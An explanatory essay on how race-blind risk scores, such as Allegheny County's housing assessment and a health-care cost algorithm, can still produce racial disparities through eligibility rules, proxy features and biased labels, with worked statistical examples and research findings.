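# Why race-blind risk scores can still produce racial disparities: eligibility criteria and proxy features

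## What is a race-blind risk score, and where does it sit in a decision?

A risk score is a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of some outcome. Public agencies use these scores to decide who gets help or scrutiny. Tax authorities score returns for audit, and local homelessness agencies in the United States score homeless people because there are far fewer subsidised homes than people who need them. A score is race-blind if its makers left race out of the inputs. Black and white people can still get different results, because many other recorded facts about Americans differ by race, and so does the share of people who meet the conditions for a score to be used.

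Homelessness services are a good case to study because the score is only one step in a long procedure, and federal rules specify many of the others. In this procedure, called coordinated entry, a single local system assesses homeless people who ask for help and refers them to housing programmes.

### From assessment to enrolment

Suppose a man in his fifties has slept in his car in Pittsburgh for most of the past year. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes how he would seek help in Allegheny County, which includes the city. He contacts Allegheny Link, the county's entry point for homeless services, where a worker confirms that he is homeless and then assesses him.

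Until August 2020 the assessment was a long interview using the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability questionnaire that was then the most common tool in the country. The county now relies mainly on the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a statistical model that turns records the county already holds into a score from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. Each recorded fact the model uses is called a feature. The man's features come from jail and court files, health and child welfare records, his past use of shelters and assisted housing, his household, and census data about his neighbourhood. The model can also use his age, but it does not use his race.

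A model learns how features relate to risk from past cases whose outcomes are known. The recorded outcome it learns to predict is called the label. The first version of the AHA had three labels, all measured over the twelve months after an assessment: a jail stay, a behavioural health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and four or more Medicaid-funded visits to an emergency room. *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' own account of the tool, reports that a 2025 update added a fourth label, homelessness itself.

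Once the man has a score, the worker checks which programmes he can enter. These checks use eligibility criteria, the conditions that a person must meet, or that give him priority, whatever his score. The worker asks whether he counts as chronically homeless, a federal status that combines a disability with at least a year of homelessness, because this can move him ahead of others. Veteran status, disability and fleeing domestic violence also matter, in combination with the score. A coordinator then puts him on the waiting list for each type of housing he qualifies for.

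If staff cannot reach him within 45 days of their last contact, and he is not in a shelter or a street outreach programme, his name comes off the list. When a housing provider has a vacancy, it asks the county for a referral from the list and enrols the person referred. Enrolment brings a case manager and help with housing, but it does not guarantee a home, because he might turn down the offer or be in hospital or jail when it comes. As Cheng and colleagues point out, strict eligibility rules leave the county's workers little freedom to change anyone's place in the queue, much less than a judge has in setting bail.

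A threshold is the score at which a decision changes. Some agencies set theirs in advance. On a waiting list, the threshold changes with the number of vacancies, which determines how far down the ranking the county can go. The threshold for a given month is the score of the last person referred, so a score of 8 might be enough one month and too low the next.

### Why anyone has to be ranked

Most of what follows concerns two kinds of programme, permanent supportive housing and rapid rehousing. Permanent supportive housing combines a tenancy that has no set end date with services that help the tenant live independently. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuum of Care Program* (2019), it can serve only individuals with disabilities and families in which someone has a disability. Rapid rehousing is open to people with or without disabilities. It pays part or all of the rent on an ordinary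 tenancy for up to 24 months and can add services, including a monthly meeting with a case manager. A third kind, transitional housing, provides a temporary stay of up to 24 months, but the federal government has funded no new transitional housing projects since 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HUD's FY2026 Continuum of Care Program Competition* (2026).

Allegheny County DHS reports that referrals to its permanent supportive housing and rapid rehousing exceed capacity every year. There was also a national shortage when the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued its *Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness and Other Vulnerable Homeless Persons* (2016). In 2015 the country had 83,170 chronically homeless individuals, plus 13,105 people in chronically homeless families, and 59,329 federally funded supportive beds reserved for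 them. The real shortage was worse than these figures suggest, because beds with no limit on the length of stay don't become available very often.

When housing is scarce, there must be some rule for choosing who gets it, and a score is only one option. HUD complained in the same notice that many providers still housed people first come, first served, or picked the applicants most likely to succeed as tenants and screened out those with the most serious problems. HUD preferred ranking people by how long they had been homeless and how severe their needs were.

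HUD distributes its main homelessness grants through local bodies called Continuums of Care, each covering a city, county or region. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each one to run a centralised or coordinated assessment system that includes "a comprehensive and standardized assessment tool". HUD describes this requirement a little more loosely, as a standardised tool or process. Both versions require consistency, but neither prescribes the VI-SPDAT, a predictive model or even a numerical score.

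The same regulations require each Continuum of Care to write down how it decides who is eligible for assistance and, separately, how it decides which eligible people get each kind of housing. HUD recommends an order of priority, but once a Continuum of Care adopts it, the providers it funds must follow it. A community can then have two rankings, one from its scoring tool and one from the priority order, and HUD has had to address how to reconcile them.

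Supply is also in dispute. In its 2026 funding round, HUD tried to reserve $1.3 billion of roughly $4 billion for programmes that had never received federal money, with a strong preference for transitional housing and services over permanent housing. Barnett (2026) reports in *Homelessness Agency Shuffles Project List to Include More Housing* that the change forced the authority for Seattle's county to cut its core request for existing permanent housing by as much as 58 per cent. A federal court in Rhode Island struck down the reservation on 20 November 2026, and the administration is appealing, as Hernandez (2026) reports in *Rhode Island nonprofits face uncertainty as Trump administration appeals HUD funding ruling*. Either outcome will move the threshold on waiting lists across the country, even if no scoring model changes.

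### What race-blindness covers

A risk score can be written as f(x), where x is a person's features and f is the scoring rule. Race-blindness is a property of f, meaning that two people with identical features get identical scores, whatever their race. This protects against one kind of wrong, since nobody can give a person a worse score by entering "Black" on a form.

Race-blindness puts no constraint on the other features, x. If two racial groups differ in how often they have a jail record, or in which neighbourhoods they live, their scores can differ too, and so can the share of each group above a given threshold. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that is statistically associated with race and can stand in for it, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. It may also be a good predictor of the label.

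Race-blindness also has no bearing on what happens outside f. A racial disparity is any difference between racial groups in scores or outcomes, whatever its cause and whether or not somebody can justify it. For housing, the outcome of interest is enrolment, and the chance of enrolment is a product of several chances:

P(enrolled) = P(eligible) × P(score above threshold, if eligible) × P(enrolled, if eligible and above threshold)

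Suppose that 40 of every 100 homeless adults in group A meet a programme's eligibility criteria, compared with 30 of every 100 in group B. In both groups, half of the eligible people score above the threshold (20 in group A and 15 in group B), and four in five of those enrol (16 and 12). Members of group A are therefore a third more likely to get a place. An analyst who looked only at the scores of eligible people would miss this disparity, because the same share of them cleared the threshold in each group.

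### Four places where racial differences can enter

The features are the most obvious place where information about race remains after the race column is deleted. Census data about a neighbourhood carry it wherever Black and white residents live apart, and jail and court records carry it wherever the two groups have had different dealings with the police.

The label is easier to overlook because it looks like a plain fact. A housing agency cares about how much harm a person will come to without a home, but nobody records that, so the AHA's designers used what the county does record. An emergency room visit appears in the data only if the person went and Medicaid paid, so an equally ill person who stays away from hospitals counts as a lower risk. A jail stay reflects where police patrol and whom they arrest as well as what the person did. If any of this varies by race, a model can predict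 its label very accurately and still misjudge need more for one group than for another, and more data of the same kind will not fix that.

Eligibility rules are separate from the score. Congress, HUD and the local Continuum of Care set them, often years before anyone builds a model, and a county that replaces its scoring tool normally leaves them unchanged. A person without a disability cannot enter permanent supportive housing, whatever their score. So if the share of people who meet a criterion differs by race, that difference carries over to enrolment, as in the invented example above.

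A model that uses county records has little data on a person who has just arrived, and missing records look much like an uneventful history. Allegheny County therefore requires workers to use a short questionnaire, the Alt-AHA, when, among other cases, the person's identity has been in the county's data system for less than 90 days or the person has not lived in the county consistently. The county then ranks the person on the higher of the two scores. This is a sensible precaution, but because the second assessment can raise someone's position and never lower it, a racial group whose members more often have sparse records also gets more chances to move up. The 45-day contact rule handles missing information more crudely, by removing people from the list for lack of contact.

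Different people have the power to change each of these. Modellers choose the features and, within the limits of what agencies record, the label. They usually have no say over who may enter a programme, and the treatment of thin files depends partly on office procedure. An audit confined to the model will therefore miss much of what can go wrong.

### Disability and veteran status in law

Two terms from American discrimination law loosely apply here. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, and disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one racial group more than another. Leaving race out of a score mainly addresses claims of disparate treatment and does little to address claims of disparate impact.

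Disability is a protected characteristic, as race is, although disability and veteran status are often described as "unprotected". The Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination because of disability as well as race, and it applies to HUD's programmes in general under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Other Federal requirements*. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act also protect disabled people. The homelessness regulations themselves require providers to market their housing without regard to a list of characteristics that includes both race and "handicap".

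A whole programme can admit only people with disabilities because disability law mainly protects people from being worse off because they are disabled, and it leaves room for benefits reserved for them. In 2008, Congress made explicit that a person without a disability cannot bring a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act for being treated worse for not being disabled. A housing programme that admitted only one race would have no such defence.

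The preference has limits. HUD says providers may rank applicants by level of need, but ranking them by specific disability would breach fair housing requirements. Providers may design a building's services for one condition, but they may not turn away an otherwise eligible person with a different disability who could benefit from them. The rule is not entirely clear-cut, since HUD also discusses projects with permission to target people with serious mental illness in the same notice.

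Veteran status is protected less consistently, and the Fair Housing Act does not list it. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate against people for their military service, and some states, such as Washington, also protect veterans in housing. Here too, the law can protect a group and still allow programs to favor it. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a project to serve only a particular group of homeless people, such as veterans or the chronically homeless, if the housing meets a local need and admission does not discriminate against a protected class. The general permission to serve one group was still in force in January 2025, according to the text FindLaw reproduces.

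A veterans-only building can refuse Black and white applicants who never served in the armed forces on the same terms. If Black and white homeless people served at different rates, the racial make-up of the building's tenants may still differ from that of the homeless population.

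## How can a feature that is not race carry race into a score?

Racial differences can get into a race-blind score in three ways. A feature may predict the outcome and also be more common in one group. A feature's weight may be too high or too low because the feature partly stands in for race, which the model leaves out. Or the label may understate need more for one group than for the other. All three can occur in the same score.

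### A real predictor that is more common in one group

Imagine a model with a single feature, an eviction in the past five years, and two racial groups of equal size. In group A, 60 per cent of people have an eviction on record. In group B, 40 per cent do. Suppose an eviction raises anyone's chance of the outcome by 20 percentage points, whichever group they belong to. A model that gets this right gives the feature a weight of 0.20, and the groups' average scores differ by

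0.20 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.040

or 4 percentage points.

The model is accurate here, and more data or a better algorithm would not change the gap, but the gap could still be unjust. If landlords evict members of group A sooner for the same missed rent, an eviction partly reflects how landlords treated people, and it may also cause harm that makes the outcome more likely. The prediction is then accurate because of the unfair treatment, so testing the model's accuracy can't reveal the problem.

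### A weight that absorbs part of race

Now suppose that members of group A are also more likely to have the outcome than members of group B with the same eviction record. Write the true relationship as

y = a + b·x + c·r + error

where y is the outcome, x is 1 for a person with an eviction and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Keep b at 0.20 and set c at 0.10. Race itself need not cause those extra 10 points. They stand for everything that affects the outcome, differs between the groups and is missing from the model, such as savings or the quality of local clinics.

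An analyst who wants a race-blind score drops r and fits y on x alone. The weight on x then changes, an effect that statisticians call omitted-variable bias:

fitted weight = b + c × Cov(x, r) / Var(x)

Cov(x, r) is the covariance of the feature and race, which measures how much they vary together, and Var(x) is the variance of the feature, which measures how much it differs from person to person. In this example, the covariance divided by the variance equals the share of people with an eviction who belong to group A minus the share of people without one who do. Since the groups are the same size, these shares are 60 and 40 per cent, so the ratio is 0.20 (0.05 divided by 0.25). The fitted weight is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.22.

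The gap in average scores is now 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.044. Of this, 0.040 was there before, because a real predictor is more common in group A. The other 0.004 comes from the weight having absorbed some of the predictive power of race.

To check this, let a be 0.10. Among people with an eviction, the chance of the outcome is 40 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. Since 60 per cent of them are in group A, their average is 36 per cent. Among people without an eviction, the chance is 20 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B. Since 40 per cent of them are in group A, their average is 14 per cent. The difference between the two averages is 22 percentage points.

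With the same figures, everyone with an eviction gets a score of 0.36, which is 4 percentage points too low for group A and 6 too high for group B. Everyone without one gets 0.14, which is 6 points too low for group A and 4 too high for group B. The groups' true average outcomes differ by 14 points, more than three times the difference in their average scores. Absorption therefore corrects only a small part of the race-blind model's underestimate of group A's risk.

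How this affects group A depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to housing, members of group A get less help than their risk would warrant, and absorption works slightly in their favour. If it leads to a tax audit, they escape some scrutiny, and absorption works against them. If c were −0.10, absorption would narrow the score gap instead of widening it, with a fitted weight of 0.18 and a gap of 0.036. Modellers can remove the absorbed part by using race when they fit the weights and then ignoring it when they score people.

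The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, measured absorption in real data on car insurance, where insurers use people's credit histories to predict how much they will claim. Its report *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) compares predictions made with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, using policies from 2000 and 2001 supplied by five firms with 27 per cent of the national market. According to slides on the study, hosted by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2007), using credit scores without the controls raised predicted claims by an average of 10.0 per cent for African Americans and 4.2 per cent for Hispanics. With the controls, the increases were 8.9 and 3.5 per cent.

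The FTC attributed the differences, 1.1 points for African Americans and 0.7 points for Hispanics, to credit scores acting as a proxy for race and ethnicity. That is about a ninth of the whole effect for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. Most of the gap remained when the model included race, which suggests that credit scores predicted claims within each group and that African Americans and Hispanics had worse scores on average.

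Because the controls included neighbourhood income, these differences do not isolate race. The trade publication insideARM reported that Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the five commissioners, dissented because she distrusted the underlying data. The computer scientist Tschantz (2022) also describes a weakness in the method in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*. Some ways of fitting a model split the weight evenly between two features that carry the same information. Adding race to the model can therefore halve a feature's weight even if that feature is the more direct cause of the outcome, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that it had been standing in for race.

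### A label that understates need

The outcome y, which so far has stood for whatever the agency cares about, is in practice a recorded label. The best-known case of a label that misjudges need comes from American health care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of extra nursing and appointments for people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

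The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with records of what later happened to the patients, a combination outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

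The algorithm did well at predicting cost, which was its label. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, respectively $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5 per cent. But it did badly as a measure of health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

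Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spend less on a Black patient than on a white patient who is equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year, and it was still $1,144 when the researchers accounted for which conditions patients had. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that Black patients trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them, but their data could not separate these explanations.

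Comparing only average scores would have missed the problem, and might have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients. They were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, so their average score was slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and their care cost more in total.

To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The widely quoted 46.5 per cent figure depends on patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm would know in advance. The researchers also measured need by the number of chronic conditions.

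In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, without race, but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of those with the top 3 per cent of scores when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Since only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the label was responsible for the differences. The loss of accuracy in predicting spending was modest. The top 3 per cent accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending under the total cost model and 12.1 per cent under the chronic conditions model.

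The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had reduced the disparity much less. Of the patients who entered the programme at the hospital, 19.2 per cent were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

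Health-related labels may not all err in the same direction. Black patients in this study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients but nearly twice as many emergency visits. The Allegheny Housing Assessment uses emergency visits as one of its labels and does not use total cost, so it could just as well overstate the relative need of Black people as understate it. Finding out which would require a separate measure of need.

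### How weak signals add up

A single feature usually predicts race only weakly. In the eviction example, someone who guessed "group A" for everyone with an eviction and "group B" for everyone else would be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. But models use many features, and features that each predict race weakly can predict it well together.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, use the term "redundant encoding" for cases where other features reveal a protected attribute such as race or sex. They list it among the ways to defeat "fairness through blindness", the idea that a decision is fair if it ignores protected attributes. In their example, deleting the Facebook fields in which a man gives his sex and the sex he is interested in would almost certainly not hide that he is gay, because an earlier study had found that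 his male friends' sexual preferences could predict it. Redundant encoding can affect decisions even if nobody knows it exists. In an article that Tschantz quotes, the information scientist Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst similarly warn that even very careful data miners can accidentally produce models that pick out proxies.

Calling race redundant can mean that the other features are enough to predict it. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues describe a strong version of this claim, in which the probability that a model encodes race approaches one as the number of features grows. They add that the claim is common in theory but has had little empirical support. Calling race redundant can also mean that adding race to a particular model doesn't change its scores.

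If the other features predict race perfectly, adding race to a sufficiently flexible model does not change its scores. But the scores can also stay the same when the features predict race poorly. If c were zero in the eviction example, adding race would change nothing, even though an eviction would still be a poor guide to anyone's race. An agency that finds identical scores with and without race therefore cannot tell from this how well its records reveal race. Race may be irrelevant in its model, or the model may have already reconstructed race from the other features.

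Suppose there are 20 features like the eviction record, each present in 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, and each independent of the rest within a group. Members of group A have 12 of these features on average, and members of group B have 8. A rule that guesses group A for anyone with more than 10, group B for anyone with fewer, and picks at random at exactly 10 is right about 81 per cent of the time. With 100 features, the averages are 60 and 40, and the same rule with a cutoff of 50 is right about 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy improves because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of features, while the spread of individuals around each average grows only with the square root of that number, so the groups overlap less.

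This also affects how much of race the weights absorb. In a linear model with several features, the absorbed part of the score gap is c × R², where R² is the share of the variation in race that a linear model can explain using those features. With one feature, R² is 0.04, which gives the 0.004 from before. Suppose the eviction still has its own effect of 0.20 and none of the added features affects the outcome. The model will still give the added features weight because they help predict race.

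| Independent features | Group guessed correctly | Absorbed part of score gap | Total score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 81% | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.081 | 0.121 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.100 | 0.140 |

In the last row, the race-blind model is the same as one that uses race, and its score gap matches the true gap in outcomes. Absorption was minor with one feature, but here it accounts for most of the gap. The FTC's small estimate for a single credit score therefore can't be applied to a model with hundreds of inputs.

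This accuracy depends heavily on the features being independent within each group, and in real records they rarely are. Someone who has been in jail is more likely to have a court file, and someone with a court file is more likely to have lost a tenancy. If the 100 features were all copies of one, accuracy would stay at 60 per cent. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between every pair would cut the accuracy of 100 features from 98 to about 73 per cent, and adding more features of the same kind would not raise it above about 74.

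Dependence between features can also make a trait easier to guess. Tschantz gives the example of the language a family speaks at home, which is a much better sign of being an immigrant once you know which country the home is in. So you can learn very little about how well a model encodes race by counting its features, and you can only find out by testing it on actual records.

### Redlining and the meaning of "proxy discrimination"

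The classic American case of a proxy for race is redlining, in which lenders and other businesses denied services to whole neighbourhoods, usually because the residents were poor or not white. A bank could do this using applicants' addresses, without asking their race. Dwork and colleagues treat redlining as a form of redundant encoding. They also describe a broader version, in which a business cuts off a segment of the population where a protected group is over-represented, even if most people in that segment are outside the group.

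Redlining is easy to condemn because the people who drew the lines considered racial composition. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that the American term "proxy discrimination" originally referred to deliberate acts of this kind. It is harder to say whether the term should apply when a program picks the neighbourhoods, nobody intended harm, and address does predict who will repay.

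Tschantz compared earlier definitions of a proxy and broke them into separate elements. The most basic is capacity, which is how accurately the proxy can recreate race. The next is use, which means that the proxy affects the model's output. A proxy that has the capacity to recreate race but isn't used does no harm. Weerts and colleagues give the example of photographs in a face recognition system. Almost any modern algorithm can detect skin colour from them, but a given system might not use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

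Both elements are matters of degree, and capacity also depends on the population. A feature might have no correlation with race across Georgia but a strong one in Atlanta, so the same hiring tool could contain a proxy in Atlanta but not in the state as a whole. Tschantz also lists elements, all present in redlining, that strengthen a case without being essential. They include the absence of race itself from the model, decisions that differ by race, and use of the proxy because of its link with race.

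In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues wanted a definition of proxy use that a computer could check. Under their definition, a program uses a proxy for race if some calculation inside it is strongly associated with race and affects the final output. A person must then judge whether that use is acceptable, since there may be a good business reason for it.

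Datta and colleagues illustrate their definition of proxy use with a bank that serves four postal areas, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the white areas, whether an applicant lives in a white area is associated with race and determines who gets a loan, so this is proxy use. If it lends in one white area and one Black area, address still determines who gets a loan, but the lending rule is no longer associated with race, so this is not proxy use. A bank trying to hide proxy use might lend in the white areas and balance its figures with offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Its offers would then show no association with race, and an audit of outcomes would find nothing wrong. Datta and colleagues' test would detect the proxy use because the code still calculates whether an applicant lives in a white area.

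The association has to run in both directions: the calculation must predict race, and race must predict the calculation. This requirement clears the bank with one area of each kind. A full postal code predicts race, but race does not predict a postal code, so an auditor cannot condemn a model merely because it takes postal codes as an input. Without this condition nearly every model with a rich set of features would fail. Datta and colleagues measure the association on a scale from 0 to 1:

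association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here X is the result of the calculation, Z is race, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once you know Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. Influence is the chance that the output would change if the calculation's result for one person were replaced with the result for another person chosen at random. If half of the applicants live in white areas and address reveals race perfectly, the redlining bank scores 1 for association and 0.5 for influence. The eviction record in the earlier example scores only about 0.015 for association, so it would fall below any sensible threshold and not be flagged.

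Ignoring a weak influence is reasonable for one feature, but many weak influences can add up. Datta and colleagues' method can test some combinations, such as part of a sum, but they acknowledge that it could miss a strong influence spread across many different calculations. The method also requires the program's code and data on people's race. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four conditions they consider reasonable, so theirs depends on how the program is written. As a result, the method could find a proxy in one program but not in another that always gives the same answers. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) extends the approach from yes-or-no decisions to numerical predictions, which are closer to how a risk score works, and tests it on two predictive policing applications.

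Defining a proxy as any feature that is associated with race and influences the score may still be too broad. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell trait, which doctors might use to predict sickle-cell anaemia. The result is associated with race and influences the prediction, but it would be strange to call the test a proxy for race when it detects the cause of the disease. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz use a narrower definition, which Weerts and colleagues set out with causal diagrams. Under it, proxy discrimination occurs only when a feature predicts the outcome because of its link with the protected characteristic. An insurer would be discriminating by proxy if it used membership of a Huntington's disease support group in place of the genetic mutation. Scoring the vocabulary in a job application would not be proxy discrimination if education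 explained both the vocabulary and the applicants' qualifications, even if religious applicants scored worse.

This narrower definition corresponds roughly to absorption. In the eviction example, 0.20 of the weight reflects what an eviction predicts among people of the same race and 0.02 comes from its link with race, so the feature is one-eleventh a proxy by this definition. Datta and colleagues' test measures the whole feature's association and influence without separating the two parts. Tschantz doubts that any single definition could work as a rule for banning features, because a strict one would rule out almost all classification and a lenient one would cover only a small part of people's concerns.

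None of these definitions addresses a bad label. Tschantz explicitly sets that problem aside and assumes, in the paper's main example of a parole board, that everyone accepts reconviction as a substitute for reoffending. But the label was the main fault in the health care algorithm. Even if its makers had removed every trace of race from the features, so that Black and white patients had the same distribution of scores, Black patients would still have averaged 0.7 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

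## How well can race be recovered from ordinary records?

Researchers test how much a set of records reveals about race by training a model to predict it from everything else in the records, using people whose race is known. The predictions range from little better than chance to almost perfect, and their accuracy depends much more on what the records contain than on how many features they have.

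### A name and an address

The usual American method for estimating race from a name and an address is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. It draws on three tables: the racial make-up of people with each surname (from the 2010 census), the frequency of each first name within each race (from mortgage applications), and the share of each race's members who live in a given area (from a Census Bureau survey). The formula multiplies the three:

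P(R | S, F, G) = P(R | S) × P(F | R) × P(G | R) / Σ [P(r | S) × P(F | r) × P(G | r)]

R is race, S is surname, F is first name and G is area. The area is ideally a census block group, which in a city covers only a few streets. The sum in the denominator runs over every race r, so the probabilities add up to one. BISG leaves out the first-name term, P(F | R).

Suppose that a man named Michael Smith lives in a certain block group in Nebraska. With the figures that Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues give for this name and place, the estimate changes as each fact comes in:

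| What is known | White | Black | American Indian or Alaska Native | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 70.9% | 23.1% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Surname and first name | 81.9% | 14.8% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Both names and block group | 86.9% | 0.4% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

The first name Michael is nearly twice as common among white people as among Black people, which lowers the chance that he is Black. His address almost rules that out, because a white American is about 39 times as likely as a Black American to live in this block group. An American Indian or Alaska Native is about 17 times as likely as a white American to live there, so the address raises the probability that he is American Indian or Alaska Native to almost 11 per cent, although neither of his names suggests this.

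Multiplying the three terms is correct only if surname, first name and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but they are often related. People called Nguyen and people called Patel, for example, fall into the same census category but tend to live in different places. Dasanaike (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* that BISG also tends to misclassify minority residents of wealthier neighbourhoods as white, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to measure disparities.

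A general-purpose language model can also infer race, without any tables. Dasanaike gave several models a voter's name and county and asked for the voter's race. On 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four groups, a low-cost Google model called Gemini 3 Flash was right 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for BISG. The gap was widest for Black voters, of whom the language model correctly identified 81.7 per cent and BISG 48.8 per cent. Removing the first name lowered the model's accuracy to 76.0 per cent, while removing the county lowered it only to 82.8 per cent.

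This comparison puts BISG at a disadvantage because it used no first names and located voters only by county. BISG was also least accurate for Black and Asian voters, who made up half of this sample but a much smaller share of the real electorate. But nobody had trained the language model for this task, so an agency that gives such a model case notes with the names left in is probably giving it enough information to infer most people's race.

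### A thousand more features

Risk scores rarely use names, so the rest of the file matters more. Cheng and colleagues built 1,232 features from family doctors' records for 5,178,620 patients who had reported their race. Of these features, 21 were the name and address probabilities that BIFSG uses. The others covered age, sex, marital status, state, smoking, language, insurance, visits, allergies, vital signs, 1,000 diagnosis codes and 55 measures of medical procedures, with markers for missing information. The researchers chose diagnosis codes that earlier studies had linked to race or that were associated with race in their own data, so the test had a good chance of detecting redundant encoding. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on 80 per cent of the patients and tested them on the rest.

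Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Suppose a model ranks all patients by their estimated chance of being Black, and a researcher labels everyone above some cut-off as Black. Precision is the share of labelled patients who are Black, and recall is the share of Black patients who get the label. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect model. Random guessing scores about the group's share of all patients, which was 0.09 for Black patients and 0.75 for white patients. The micro version of the measure weights every patient equally, so it depends mostly on the results for white patients, while the macro version weights every racial group equally.

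Given the same name and address probabilities, a random forest did better than the BIFSG formula, with a micro AUPRC of 0.934 against 0.898 and a macro AUPRC of 0.666 against 0.597. Cheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to nonlinear relationships in the data that the formula cannot capture. They then separated Asian patients from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, which lowered micro AUPRC to 0.933 and macro AUPRC to 0.585. Adding the other 1,211 features in stages raised micro AUPRC only to 0.944 and macro AUPRC to 0.621. More than half of the micro AUPRC gain came from the first stage, which included age, sex, marital status and state.

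The table shows recall for each group when the model had to be at least 50 per cent sure.

| Group | Share of patients | Recall, name and address only | Recall, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Black | 9.0% | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| Asian | 2.2% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.5% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 0.2% | 7.0% | 7.4% |

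Even with every feature, the model missed more than half of the Black patients. Another common measure, the AUC, would have hidden this because it was 0.931 for Black patients. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a group is small, a model can rank most of its members above most other people and still give many of them too low a probability to classify them as members.

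The extra features added so little because they overlapped with each other and with what names and addresses had already revealed. As the earlier example of 100 weak features showed, even a slight correlation between features greatly reduces what they reveal together. Some of the records were also sparse, listing Spanish as the preferred language of only 0.18 per cent of patients, although 12.6 per cent were Hispanic. And micro AUPRC could not rise much, since three-quarters of the patients were white and the model already identified nearly all of them.

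Cheng and colleagues also ran the test without names and addresses, which is closer to the position of a typical risk score. Each new batch of features improved the guesses, but all of them together predicted race less accurately than names and addresses alone. The researchers conclude that redundant encoding depends less on the size of a dataset than on whether it contains a few very informative inputs, and that race remained uncertain for many patients in theirs. They do not rule out stronger encoding in other datasets, and cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which the inputs that lenders traditionally use to price loans predicted race better than ZIP codes did, so banning ZIP codes from those lenders' models would have left the better predictors in place.

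### Police reports without the names

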